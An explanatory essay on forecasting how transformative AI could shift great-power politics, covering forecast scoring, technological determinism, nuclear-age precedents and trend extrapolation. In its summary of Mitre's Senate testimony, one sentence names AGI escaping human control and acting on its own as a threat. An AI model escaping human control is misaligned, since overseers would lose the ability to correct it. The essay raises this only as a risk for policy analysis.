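# Forecasting the Geopolitical Effects of Transformative AI When Outcomes Depend on Human Decisions

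## What is being forecast, and the steps from technology to world politics

Forecasting the geopolitical effects of transformative AI means estimating how advanced AI will change the balance of power between states, the risk of war and the rules that states follow. Think tanks, governments, AI companies and forecasting platforms all make these forecasts. Much of the outcome depends on decisions that people have not yet made, and some of those people read the forecasts.

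RAND, an American research organisation, has built an exercise around a case of this kind. Participants advise the US president. They receive intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to achieve, within 12 months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Then a leading American AI company asks Washington for direct support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI. The participants represent only the American side, but if officials in Beijing learned of the company's claim, they too would have to decide how to respond to a rival that may soon have AGI.

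*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise. Participants faced the same scenario each time but disagreed about what to do. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it cut short the government's normal procedures. Others worried more about the technology's safety and would have given up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. Participants' views also depended on how much time they thought was available, which in turn depended on what they took "AGI" to mean.

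A tabletop exercise is poor evidence of what a real president would do. Girven, who describes 52 runs of RAND's nine scenarios, says their aim is preparedness, not prediction. Still, the disagreement shows why a forecast that stops at the arrival of AGI is incomplete. The same technology could lead to very different worlds ten years later, depending on whether the two sides run crash programmes or sign a treaty.

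### Terms

A transformative technology is one whose spread changes economies, armed forces and societies on the scale of the steam engine, electricity or nuclear weapons. Steam and electricity are general purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement and end up with many uses across the economy. Nuclear weapons have very few uses, yet they permanently changed relations between the great powers. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) therefore distinguish between an extreme effect on one important domain, the broad effect of a general purpose technology, and a break as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. All three changes are practically irreversible. They note that AI already makes widespread surveillance possible, but they think that whether it permanently strengthens authoritarian governments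 against dissent depends more on politics than on technology. This view runs against technological determinism, the family of claims that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

Here, AGI means AI that performs most cognitive or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, so a forecast of AGI makes sense only alongside its author's definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects about eight, including some based on economically valuable work, some on the ability to pursue goals without supervision, and some on the automation of AI research itself. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to settle the disagreement with a score from 0% to 100% across the main human cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5,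 a 2025 model, scored 57%.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look outdated, but they differ by 69 years within a single survey. Governments may not notice when AI crosses the threshold, which Mitre and Predd call "unknown, potentially unknowable" in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*.

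Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, but the White House has adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement concerned AI of every kind.

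A geopolitical consequence is a change in the distribution of power among states, in the likelihood of war, or in the rules and alliances that order their relations. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre's (2025) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how AGI might cause such changes. A "wonder weapon", such as a cyber capability that allows a decisive first strike, would shift power suddenly. Wide military adoption could shift it more slowly, by altering the contest between hiders and finders or between precision and mass. AGI might also help non-experts make dangerous weapons, or escape human control and become an actor in its own right. Finally, the race to develop AGI could itself be unstable and set off a conflict instead of deterring one, even if no state has AGI yet, because governments expect it.

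### Kinds of forecast, and how to score them

A point forecast gives a single value, such as AGI arriving in 2030. A probabilistic forecast states how likely an outcome is, such as a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. A conditional forecast gives a probability assuming that a stated event or decision occurs, such as a 10% chance of a military crisis if two governments agree on limits to AI and a 25% chance if they do not. (All these figures are invented.) A scenario describes a possible future in detail for use in planning, and it does not need a probability.

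*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes four scenarios, without probabilities, that differ in who controls AI development: American companies, the American government, Chinese organisations after a surprise breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments, firms and researchers. It also reports a consensus among the experts consulted that China was "highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI". This forecast is hard to score because one reader may take "highly unlikely" to mean 2% and another 15%, and the sentence doesn't specify what would count as a major advance.

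Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. A story of five steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has only about a 33% chance of coming true. Sarma and colleagues still recommend that planners treat AGI forecasts much as they do scenarios, since defence ministries prepare for contingencies without first agreeing how likely they are. They also ask for conditional forecasts, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance is little help to an official who wants to know whether a given policy would change that chance. Both recommendations seem right, but they serve different needs. A planner can draw up a response without knowing how likely an event is, but it is much harder to choose which of several expensive responses to fund without that probability.

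The accuracy of probability forecasts can be measured, unlike that of scenarios. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without much insight. If one border dispute in ten turns violent each year, someone who gives every dispute a 10% chance is calibrated without knowing which disputes are most likely to turn violent.

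The Brier score also depends on how well the forecaster tells cases apart. Count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, subtract that number from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − result)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything gives a score of 0.25.

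AUC ("area under the curve") measures only how well a forecaster ranks events by likelihood. It is the chance that the forecaster rates a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, used it to score geopolitical forecasts from a project that began in 1988. On nuclear proliferation over 25 years, they found an AUC of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. They suspect that the figures are so high partly because the questions were easier than questions about faster-moving events. A forecaster can have a high AUC and still be badly calibrated. For example, a forecaster who gave 2% to every event that happened and 1% to every event that did not would score 1.

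All these measures need a set of questions with known answers, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of one among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Conditional forecasts are even harder to evaluate, because if governments race, nobody finds out whether forecasts about what an agreement would have brought were accurate.

### The links

Several steps lie between a new AI system and a change in world politics, and a forecast can fail at any of them.

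Capability forecasts predict what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects productivity, security or geopolitics. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

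Conversion is the step from capability to national power. According to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, building AGI would not by itself bring dominance. A state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with the alternatives, and sometimes this would prove unworkable. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, emphasizes the technology's trajectory and expects superintelligence, if it comes, to transform the whole strategic landscape. These views differ largely on whether very capable systems would speed up their own adoption. Sarma and colleagues think they might, in which case the delays in adopting earlier technologies are a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take.

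Outcomes also depend on what governments and firms decide. Governments choose what to fund, what to withhold from rivals and what to allow their armed forces to do, and CNAS expects these choices to change as states pursue AGI, come close to it and then acquire it. Segal points out that private companies now drive AI research and know more about their systems than regulators do.

Governments make these decisions in response to one another, so the effect of a chip embargo, for example, depends on how rivals respond to it. RAND researchers built a simple model of a race to AGI in which the incentives keep favouring faster development until someone designs ways to coordinate based on shared knowledge of the risks.

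Feedback completes the chain: a reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of what it forecasts.

The rules of probability tie most of this together. Let t stand for a path that the technology might take and d for a combination of decisions by the governments that matter. Then

P(outcome) = Σ P(t) × P(d | t) × P(outcome | t, d)

where the sum runs over every pair of t and d, and P(d | t) is the probability of those decisions given that path. Capability belongs in P(t). Conversion belongs in the last factor. Interaction enters twice, since each side chooses with an eye on the other and the effects of a choice depend on what the other side chose. Feedback has no term of its own. It changes P(d | t) after the forecaster has written it down.

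The formula holds as long as the listed paths and decisions cover every possibility without overlap. It keeps track of these possibilities but does not show what causes what. Decisions also change the technology's path, for example when a government restricts chips or pays for data centres, so a fuller version would have to repeat the steps for each period.

### A worked example

Suppose the outcome being forecast is a military crisis between two powers within ten years. All the numbers in this example are invented. Fast progress in AI has a probability of 0.6 and slow progress 0.4. The two governments reach an agreement with probability 0.3 if progress is fast and 0.5 if it is slow, and otherwise they race.

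| Progress | Decision | Chance of this branch | Chance of crisis within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Agreement | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| Fast | Race | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.168 |
| Slow | Agreement | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Slow | Race | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The contributions add up to a 0.236 probability of a crisis. If the forecaster knew for certain that technological progress would be fast, the probability would rise to 0.31, and if it would be slow, the probability would fall to 0.125. Knowing that governments would race would raise it to about 0.34, and knowing that they would reach an agreement would lower it to about 0.07. With these numbers, learning what the governments will decide changes the forecast more than learning how fast the technology will progress.

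Part of that 0.34 comes from what a race implies about the technology. Races are more common when progress is fast, so learning that a race is under way raises the probability of fast progress from 0.6 to about 0.68. A government that wants to know the effect of its own choice should keep that probability at 0.6. The chance of a crisis is then 0.32 with a race and 0.08 with an agreement. The difference between 0.34 and 0.32 is small, but it could be large when the decision depends closely on the technology.

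Real decisions can also combine agreement and racing. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips in the same week of November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A forecaster would have to give that combination its own branch or decide which of the two facts matters more for the outcome being forecast.

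Different crisis probabilities reverse the result. Suppose the first two sets of probabilities stay the same, but the chance of a crisis is 0.40 with fast progress and an agreement, 0.45 with fast progress and a race, 0.05 with slow progress and an agreement, and 0.10 with slow progress and a race. Learning the path now moves the forecast to about 0.44 or 0.08, while learning the decision moves it only to 0.34 or 0.22. These numbers fit the view that fast progress is dangerous whatever governments do. Whether the technology or the decisions matter more is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between outcomes.

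## How far a technology settles its own consequences

If rivalry forces every major power to adopt a useful technology, a forecaster can largely ignore what governments intend and study the technology instead. In the formula that links technology to outcomes, the decisions to adopt it would then have a probability close to 1, whatever politicians preferred. Technological determinists hold something like this view, and its critics point to many technologies that states delayed or gave up.

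### Determinism and scale

The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to rescue the idea in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He observes that scholars mostly use the phrase to dismiss theories they dislike, and instead separates it into several related claims.

A person can believe that technology shapes society without believing that it develops by its own logic, or believe the second without the first. A historian might think that governments freely chose to build railways, and that railways then changed how fast armies could mobilise whether or not anyone wanted that. Another might think that somebody was bound to invent the telephone in the 1870s, but that it did little to change relations between states.

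Some versions of the view that technology determines its own consequences are weaker. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued that technical systems gain momentum as they grow. They are easy to redirect while small, and much harder to redirect once companies, engineers and regulators depend on them. On this view, human decisions matter a great deal, but mostly early in a system's development.

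The main opponents of determinism, the social constructivists, study how particular groups of people shape a design. Their standard example is the bicycle. In the 1880s young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought it too dangerous, and for some years it was unclear which kind would prevail. A century later, nearly every industrial country had much the same bicycle. Dafoe argues that both findings can be right, each under its own conditions, and that the most important condition is the scale of analysis. Someone who looks closely at a few years sees people making choices, but those choices often cancel out across many societies and a long period.

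This is a problem for geopolitical forecasting, which usually concerns a handful of governments over ten or twenty years. A pattern that holds across centuries may not help predict which of two countries gets a weapon first.

### The mechanism

Dafoe also proposes that the long view should look deterministic because economic and military competition confine societies to a narrow set of paths. He calls this military-economic adaptationism.

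Suppose that several states could adopt a new technology and that some decline, perhaps because a guild objects or a ruler fears unrest. The adopters grow richer or field stronger forces. Eventually they conquer the others, coerce them or take their markets, unless leaders in those states foresee the danger and adopt the technology in time. Either way, states without the technology become rare. Nobody need want this result for it to happen, even though each government makes a real choice.

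Japan's Tokugawa rulers, for example, restricted firearms for some 250 years, although historians dispute how strictly. They could do this because they had pacified the country and kept most foreigners out. In 1853 American warships arrived and demanded access to Japanese ports. Within twenty-five years a new government had introduced conscription and was equipping its army with modern rifles.

The mechanism needs real competition, which Japan lacked until 1853. Leaders must also be able to see the advantage, unless the mechanism works through conquest alone. In the 1930s Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, but none could be sure how best to use them until the campaign of 1940. Leaders may also act on an imagined advantage. Walton (2019) notes in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, so a state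 may adopt a technology because of that belief alone.

Selection also takes time. In an invented example, two economies start at equal size, one growing at 2% a year without the technology and the other at 3% with it. After ten years the adopter's economy is about 10% larger, a gap its rival could easily survive. After fifty years it is 63% larger. If the technology instead raised growth to 12%, the adopter's economy would be two and a half times the size of its rival's after ten years. Much of the disagreement about AI is about which of these cases it resembles.

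A technology settles its own consequences only if rival states are also unable to abstain from it together. A state that abstains alone falls behind, but it does not if all its rivals abstain too. Whether they can arrange this depends on their incentives and on what they can verify about each other.

Dafoe presents both adaptationism and constructivist theories as special cases of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which military and economic competition is only one kind of pressure that selects which designs survive. Where buyers' tastes or voters' fears make the selection, there is no reason to expect every society to develop in the same way.

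### Two centuries of adoption

The best quantitative evidence on rivalry and technology comes from Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*. They ask why, in some periods, many countries quickly adopt many technologies at the same time. The question is mainly about adoption because most countries get most of their technology from abroad. Governments can do a lot to obstruct adoption by taxing imports, granting monopolies or setting impossible safety standards, and established industries usually want them to.

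Their model has a government, firms that oppose a new technology and consumers who want it. Both groups offer the government support in return for the policy they prefer. The government then chooses a level of support for the technology, s, between 0 and 1. With some probability p the country later gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength is drawn at random from a range of width 2γ. If the two are closely matched, both escalate. If they are not, the weaker one backs down. A higher s makes the country stronger in that dispute. The competitiveness of the international system is

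τ = p / γ

which rises when disputes are more likely or when states are closer to each other in strength. The government ends up choosing the s that maximises

3V(s; τ) + f(s) + c(s)

Here V is the expected payoff from a possible dispute, f is what firms get from the technology and c is what consumers get from it. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. Raising s helps more when τ is high, so support for new technology rises with competition. Part of the effect comes from the lobbyists, because firms that fear the country will lose a dispute have less reason to oppose the new technology.

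To test this, Milner and Solstad used data on twenty technologies, among them railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They added about 16,000 observations to an existing dataset. Adoption is the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person, and they stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not count as a failure. They measured how unevenly states share power with a standard index:

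Concentration = √[(Σ share² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where n is the number of states and each share is a state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything.

When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, expected growth in the use of a technology rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, an increase of about 31%. This effect was larger than that of war, civil war or a comparable change in how democratic a country was. The estimate controls for all three and for how widely nearby countries already used the technology.

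The main regression has 82,567 observations, but this overstates how much evidence there is, because concentration takes only one value a year for the whole world. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the test with 188 yearly averages. The relationship held, and concentration alone accounted for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. They also found that changes in concentration help predict later changes in adoption. This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, but a third factor that changed slowly over the same two centuries, such as the growth of trade, could still explain part of the relationship.

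Leaders have sometimes reasoned as the model assumes. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet managers that their country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced ones and had ten years to catch up or go under. Still, the result concerns how quickly countries adopt new technologies. They also adopted them in less competitive periods, but more slowly.

The theory may also be least applicable to the technologies AI forecasters most need it for. Milner and Solstad warn that it might fit less well for cutting-edge technology and technology close to the core of military power, such as chipmaking equipment and missile guidance. When a few states hold most of the power, they can collude to keep such technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology during the Cold War.

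### The case that AI's course is already fixed

The boldest recent statement of determinism is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They claim that "to a first approximation, the future course of civilization has already been fixed", and that people can delay or speed up a technology but cannot choose a different one.

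Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous invention as part of their evidence. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same method of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic and without knowing of each other. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that the computing power needed for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

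They also point to societies that developed apart. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years when Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, yet the Aztecs, much like the Spanish, had irrigation, street grids, taxes, a hereditary nobility and a standing army.

Attempts to control technology have a poor record, they argue. Catholic monarchies failed to contain printing, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home, and the American campaign against strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They don't count nuclear power as a counterexample, because countries that restrict it can burn coal or gas instead. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing can substitute for them, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Since AI could raise output in almost every kind of work, they expect that a country that refused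 it would soon fall far behind. They conclude that somebody will build AI that fully replaces human labour, and that the only choice is whether to help.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, so its authors have an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still worth answering, and it seems mostly right about whether a given invention will appear at all.

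Geopolitical forecasts, however, often depend on which state will be ahead. Simultaneous invention shows only that the date of a discovery hardly depends on any one inventor. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, yet the United States had the first bomb, in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. Those last four years were crucial for anyone forecasting the post-war order, though they hardly matter to someone interested only in whether humanity would get nuclear weapons. The two years between sufficient computing power and GPT-4 are likewise short for a historian, but longer than many of the leads in AI that governments now worry about.

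The Aztec example has the same problem. Aztec and Spanish societies had converged in many ways, but their remaining differences mattered more. By 1521 the Spaniards, who had steel, horses and gunpowder, had destroyed the Aztec state with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies.

Conclusions about whether societies converge also depend on which societies someone compares. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, points out that if "civilization" means a society with monuments, roads and an army, then it is circular to say that all civilizations converge on monuments, roads and armies. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing. Stone also outlasts wood, so societies that built in wood are easier to overlook. In the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers at least 400 feet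 high near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down. Arguments from competition face a related difficulty, because winners leave more evidence than losers, and a choice that survived can therefore look like the only one that could have.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but thinks that this could change, and that a civilization able to act on its intentions could choose which of the possible technologies to pursue. This is possible, but there is not much evidence for it so far. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, makes the more modest claim in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others, which would be enough to change who gains from them.

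### Technologies that states delayed or gave up

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey by Maas, collects many cases in which people held back from a technology, including long delays and deliberate abandonment. For centuries, nobody built mechanised sawmills in England because people mistakenly believed that Parliament had banned them. The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft, nuclear ramjet missiles and several space-based missile defences. The Soviet leadership stopped OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. Nobody built Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

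The true number of such cases may be higher, because people forget weapons that nobody built. When they hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

But a long list is weak evidence against adaptationism unless the technologies on it offered a large advantage over rivals, and many did not. A ten-gigaton bomb adds little for a country that can already destroy any city with a smaller one. Radiological "death dust", which Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all abandoned, was a poor substitute for an atomic bomb. French hovertrains had no bearing on the balance of power. Some of the explanations are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to the view that petrol cars were more masculine, but the limited range of batteries is at least as plausible a cause.

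AI Impacts, a group that studies long-run questions about AI, applies a stricter test. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it looks for cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The group's other case studies cover nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) draws on these studies.

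The gains from a cooler climate or a faster vaccine are large, but they spread across the world, so a state that holds back does not give its rival a military advantage. Although these cases are good evidence that people sometimes turn down a profitable technology, they are of little use for predicting military competition.

The Mechanize founders concede that human cloning looks like a real exception to their thesis, but they argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. This is a fair reply, but it narrows their thesis to the claim that states cannot forgo technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. That claim may also be impossible to disprove, since a determinist can always say afterwards that an abandoned technology must not have been worth much. A proper test needs a technology that people judged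 enormously valuable before anyone knew who would build it.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons meet that condition. Almost everyone in 1945 thought them decisive, and many people made forecasts about them.

Some of those forecasts did well. In June 1945 a committee of American bomb project scientists led by the physicist James Franck warned that an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the weapon. They thought other countries might catch up in three or four years, or in eight to ten if the Americans kept working hard. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. By the mid-1980s the world's arsenals held more than 60,000 warheads.

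Forecasts of the consequences were much less accurate. In *The Future of Mankind* (1950), the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the century ended: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. Many scientists also saw a choice between world government and ruin. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Around that time, Russell argued that the West should pressure Moscow into accepting such an authority, even at the risk of war. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years.

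In a presidential debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said that ten, fifteen or twenty states might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. At a press conference in March 1963, he spoke of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, and feared that a president in the 1970s might face as many as twenty-five.

None of this happened. There is no world government, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. There were five nuclear powers by the end of 1964. By 1975 there were six, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and India had also tested a device. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent Russia the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

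Ten states, counting South Africa, have built their own nuclear weapons. By Maas's figure of 31 to 38 programmes, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the states that considered building them did not. Some of those states hardly got beyond discussion, so the fraction overstates how much restraint there was. Even so, it is evidence against the claim that states cannot resist a technology that offers an overwhelming military advantage.

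#### The decisions that scholars credit

Kennedy's 1963 forecast described what might happen unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. Historians and political scientists give those efforts much of the credit for preventing it. Francis Gavin describes a long American campaign to keep nuclear weapons from friends as well as enemies through treaties, security guarantees and threats. Gene Gerzhoy argues that the United States got West Germany to give up its nuclear ambitions partly by threatening to withdraw military protection. American officials put similar pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Nicholas Miller finds that the threat of sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States, often before they had started a nuclear programme.

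Although competition pushed the superpowers to build thousands of warheads each, they also worked together to limit other countries' nuclear weapons, most visibly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Milner and Solstad expect such collusion in a system with two dominant states.

Other scholars explain nuclear abstention by factors within the countries that abstained. Etel Solingen argues that leaders whose power rested on trade and foreign investment had good reasons to avoid nuclear weapons, while leaders who relied on economic self-sufficiency had fewer. Jacques Hymans thinks that most leaders never wanted nuclear weapons, and that only a rare kind of nationalist does. If Hymans is right, American pressure deserves less credit than Gavin gives it, because many of the states under pressure would have abstained anyway. The cases are too few and too entangled to show how much difference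 the pressure made.

Nina Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo that developed after 1945 and made using them increasingly unthinkable for American leaders, even against enemies who could not retaliate in kind.

#### Deterrence as a feature of the technology

A determinist can answer that the bomb itself explains much of this. The best-known version of this argument comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. A country with even a modest number of weapons that would survive a surprise attack can destroy its attacker's cities, and no defence can reliably prevent it. Starting a war against such a country is therefore close to suicide. All of this follows from physical facts about the weapon and holds for governments of almost any ideology. On this account, Russell was right about the bomb's destructive power but missed how it would change the incentives for war.

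The technology also made it easier to limit the number of nuclear powers. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes large, expensive plants, which inspectors and intelligence agencies could look for. The United States could also extend its deterrent to its allies, so West Germany and Japan had less need for their own nuclear weapons.

This reply is strong on war between the superpowers but weaker on which countries built the bomb. France and West Germany faced the same Soviet army and could have relied on the same American promise of protection, but Charles de Gaulle did not trust that promise, and France tested a bomb in 1960, while West Germany never built one. Waltz himself doubted in 1993 that Japan could go on living next to nuclear powers without nuclear weapons, but more than thirty years later it still has none.

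Deterrence also depended on decisions. Governments had to pay for submarines and hardened silos before their weapons could survive a first strike. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb, its destructive power was an argument for preventive war, which President Truman rejected. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade.

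Luck may have played a part too. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would still have been 45%. At 2% a year, it would have been 20%. The record since 1945 rules out Snow's certainty, but we cannot tell from it whether deterrence made the world safe or whether the risk was moderate each year and the world was lucky.

### What competition makes predictable

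Predictions based on competition are firmest about what leading rivals will try to obtain. Once the United States had the bomb, a Soviet bomb was close to certain, and the Franck committee could predict it before Hiroshima without knowing anything about Soviet leaders' plans. The same reasoning supports a forecast that neither the United States nor China will give up advanced AI alone while it believes the other is gaining a large advantage from it, and that AI will spread over several decades to most countries with serious competitors. That spread will be faster if power becomes more evenly divided.

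A technology's physical properties are much less help in forecasting who develops it first, how long a lead lasts, how many other states follow, or whether anyone uses it in war. The physics of nuclear weapons did not settle whether there would be a Non-Proliferation Treaty or American guarantees to Germany and Japan, which shaped the resulting order at least as much as the physics did. Forecasting can still be possible when outcomes depend on decisions. The specialists whom Tetlock and colleagues studied, for example, were good at ranking countries by their chance of acquiring the bomb.

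AI may turn out to be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. Maas says that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and had no profitable use along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI earns money at every stage, and many companies develop it. But the most capable systems depend on advanced chips, and very few firms can make the equipment that produces them. As long as this bottleneck lasts, it gives a small group of governments some power over who else can build frontier AI, much as control of enrichment technology does for nuclear weapons.

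## Forecasting the technology's trajectory

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people cannot predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that people cannot predict by scientific methods how their own knowledge will grow.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about knowledge. If a scientist could work out today exactly what she will discover next year, she would already know it, so it would not be next year's discovery. Popper extended this to calculating machines and to whole societies of scientists. A machine computing its own future results would have to include that computation in its calculations, and it could not finish before the results arrived.

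If Popper is right, nobody can forecast the content of discoveries. In 1930 a biologist could not have predicted that DNA is a double helix without, in effect, discovering it, but she could have predicted that someone would find out what genes are made of. An engineer can predict that solar panels will get cheaper without knowing which improvements will make them so. Similarly, an AI forecaster cannot describe the training method behind the best system of 2030, but may be able to estimate how well that system will do on a given test.

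The argument also concerns a society's own future knowledge, but states often want to predict a rival's. In 1945 American physicists could predict much of what Soviet physicists would learn over the next four years, because they had already learned it themselves. It is therefore easier in principle to forecast a follower's discoveries than the leader's.

Popper accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, but he distrusted extrapolating from trends. He pointed out that a trend is not a law of nature, and that one that has lasted for centuries can change within a decade if the conditions behind it change. How often technological trends change this way is an empirical question.

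### Trends with error bars

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost of a technology changes by its usual percentage plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, which is negative when a technology gets cheaper. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, the technology's yearly volatility. They accumulate, unlike errors around a fixed trend line. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, the forecaster starts from the higher price and does not expect it to fall back to the old trend line.

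To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes today's log cost and adds τ times the average change over the past m years. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The K²τ part comes from the τ new shocks that will occur before the forecast date. The rest comes from error in the estimated drift, which is the average of m past changes. That average has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the variance by τ². The two parts are equal when τ equals m.

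For solar modules, K = 0.15. With m = 20, the standard deviation at five years is 0.15 × √6.25 = 0.375 in logs, or a factor of about 1.45. If the central forecast is $100, the cost has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling between $69 and $145. At 20 years the factor is 2.6. The formula assumes that the forecaster knows K. Estimating K from the same data multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is only about 1.12 here.

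Farmer and Lafond tested the method on cost data for 53 technologies that had clearly become cheaper, chosen from a set of 66 that ranged from transistors to Japanese beer. They made forecasts from each past date using only the previous five yearly changes, and compared 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large, probably because good and bad years come in runs. When they let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next, a figure they chose to fit the errors, the model matched the data well at almost every horizon.

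| Assumptions (K = 0.15) | Typical error at 5 years | Typical error at 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years of data, independent shocks | factor of 1.45 | factor of 2.6 |
| 20 years of data, shocks that carry over | factor of 1.63 | factor of 3.6 |
| 4 years of data, independent shocks | factor of 1.65 | factor of 5.2 |

The last row matters for a technology whose trend has recently changed, because older data then say little about the new drift.

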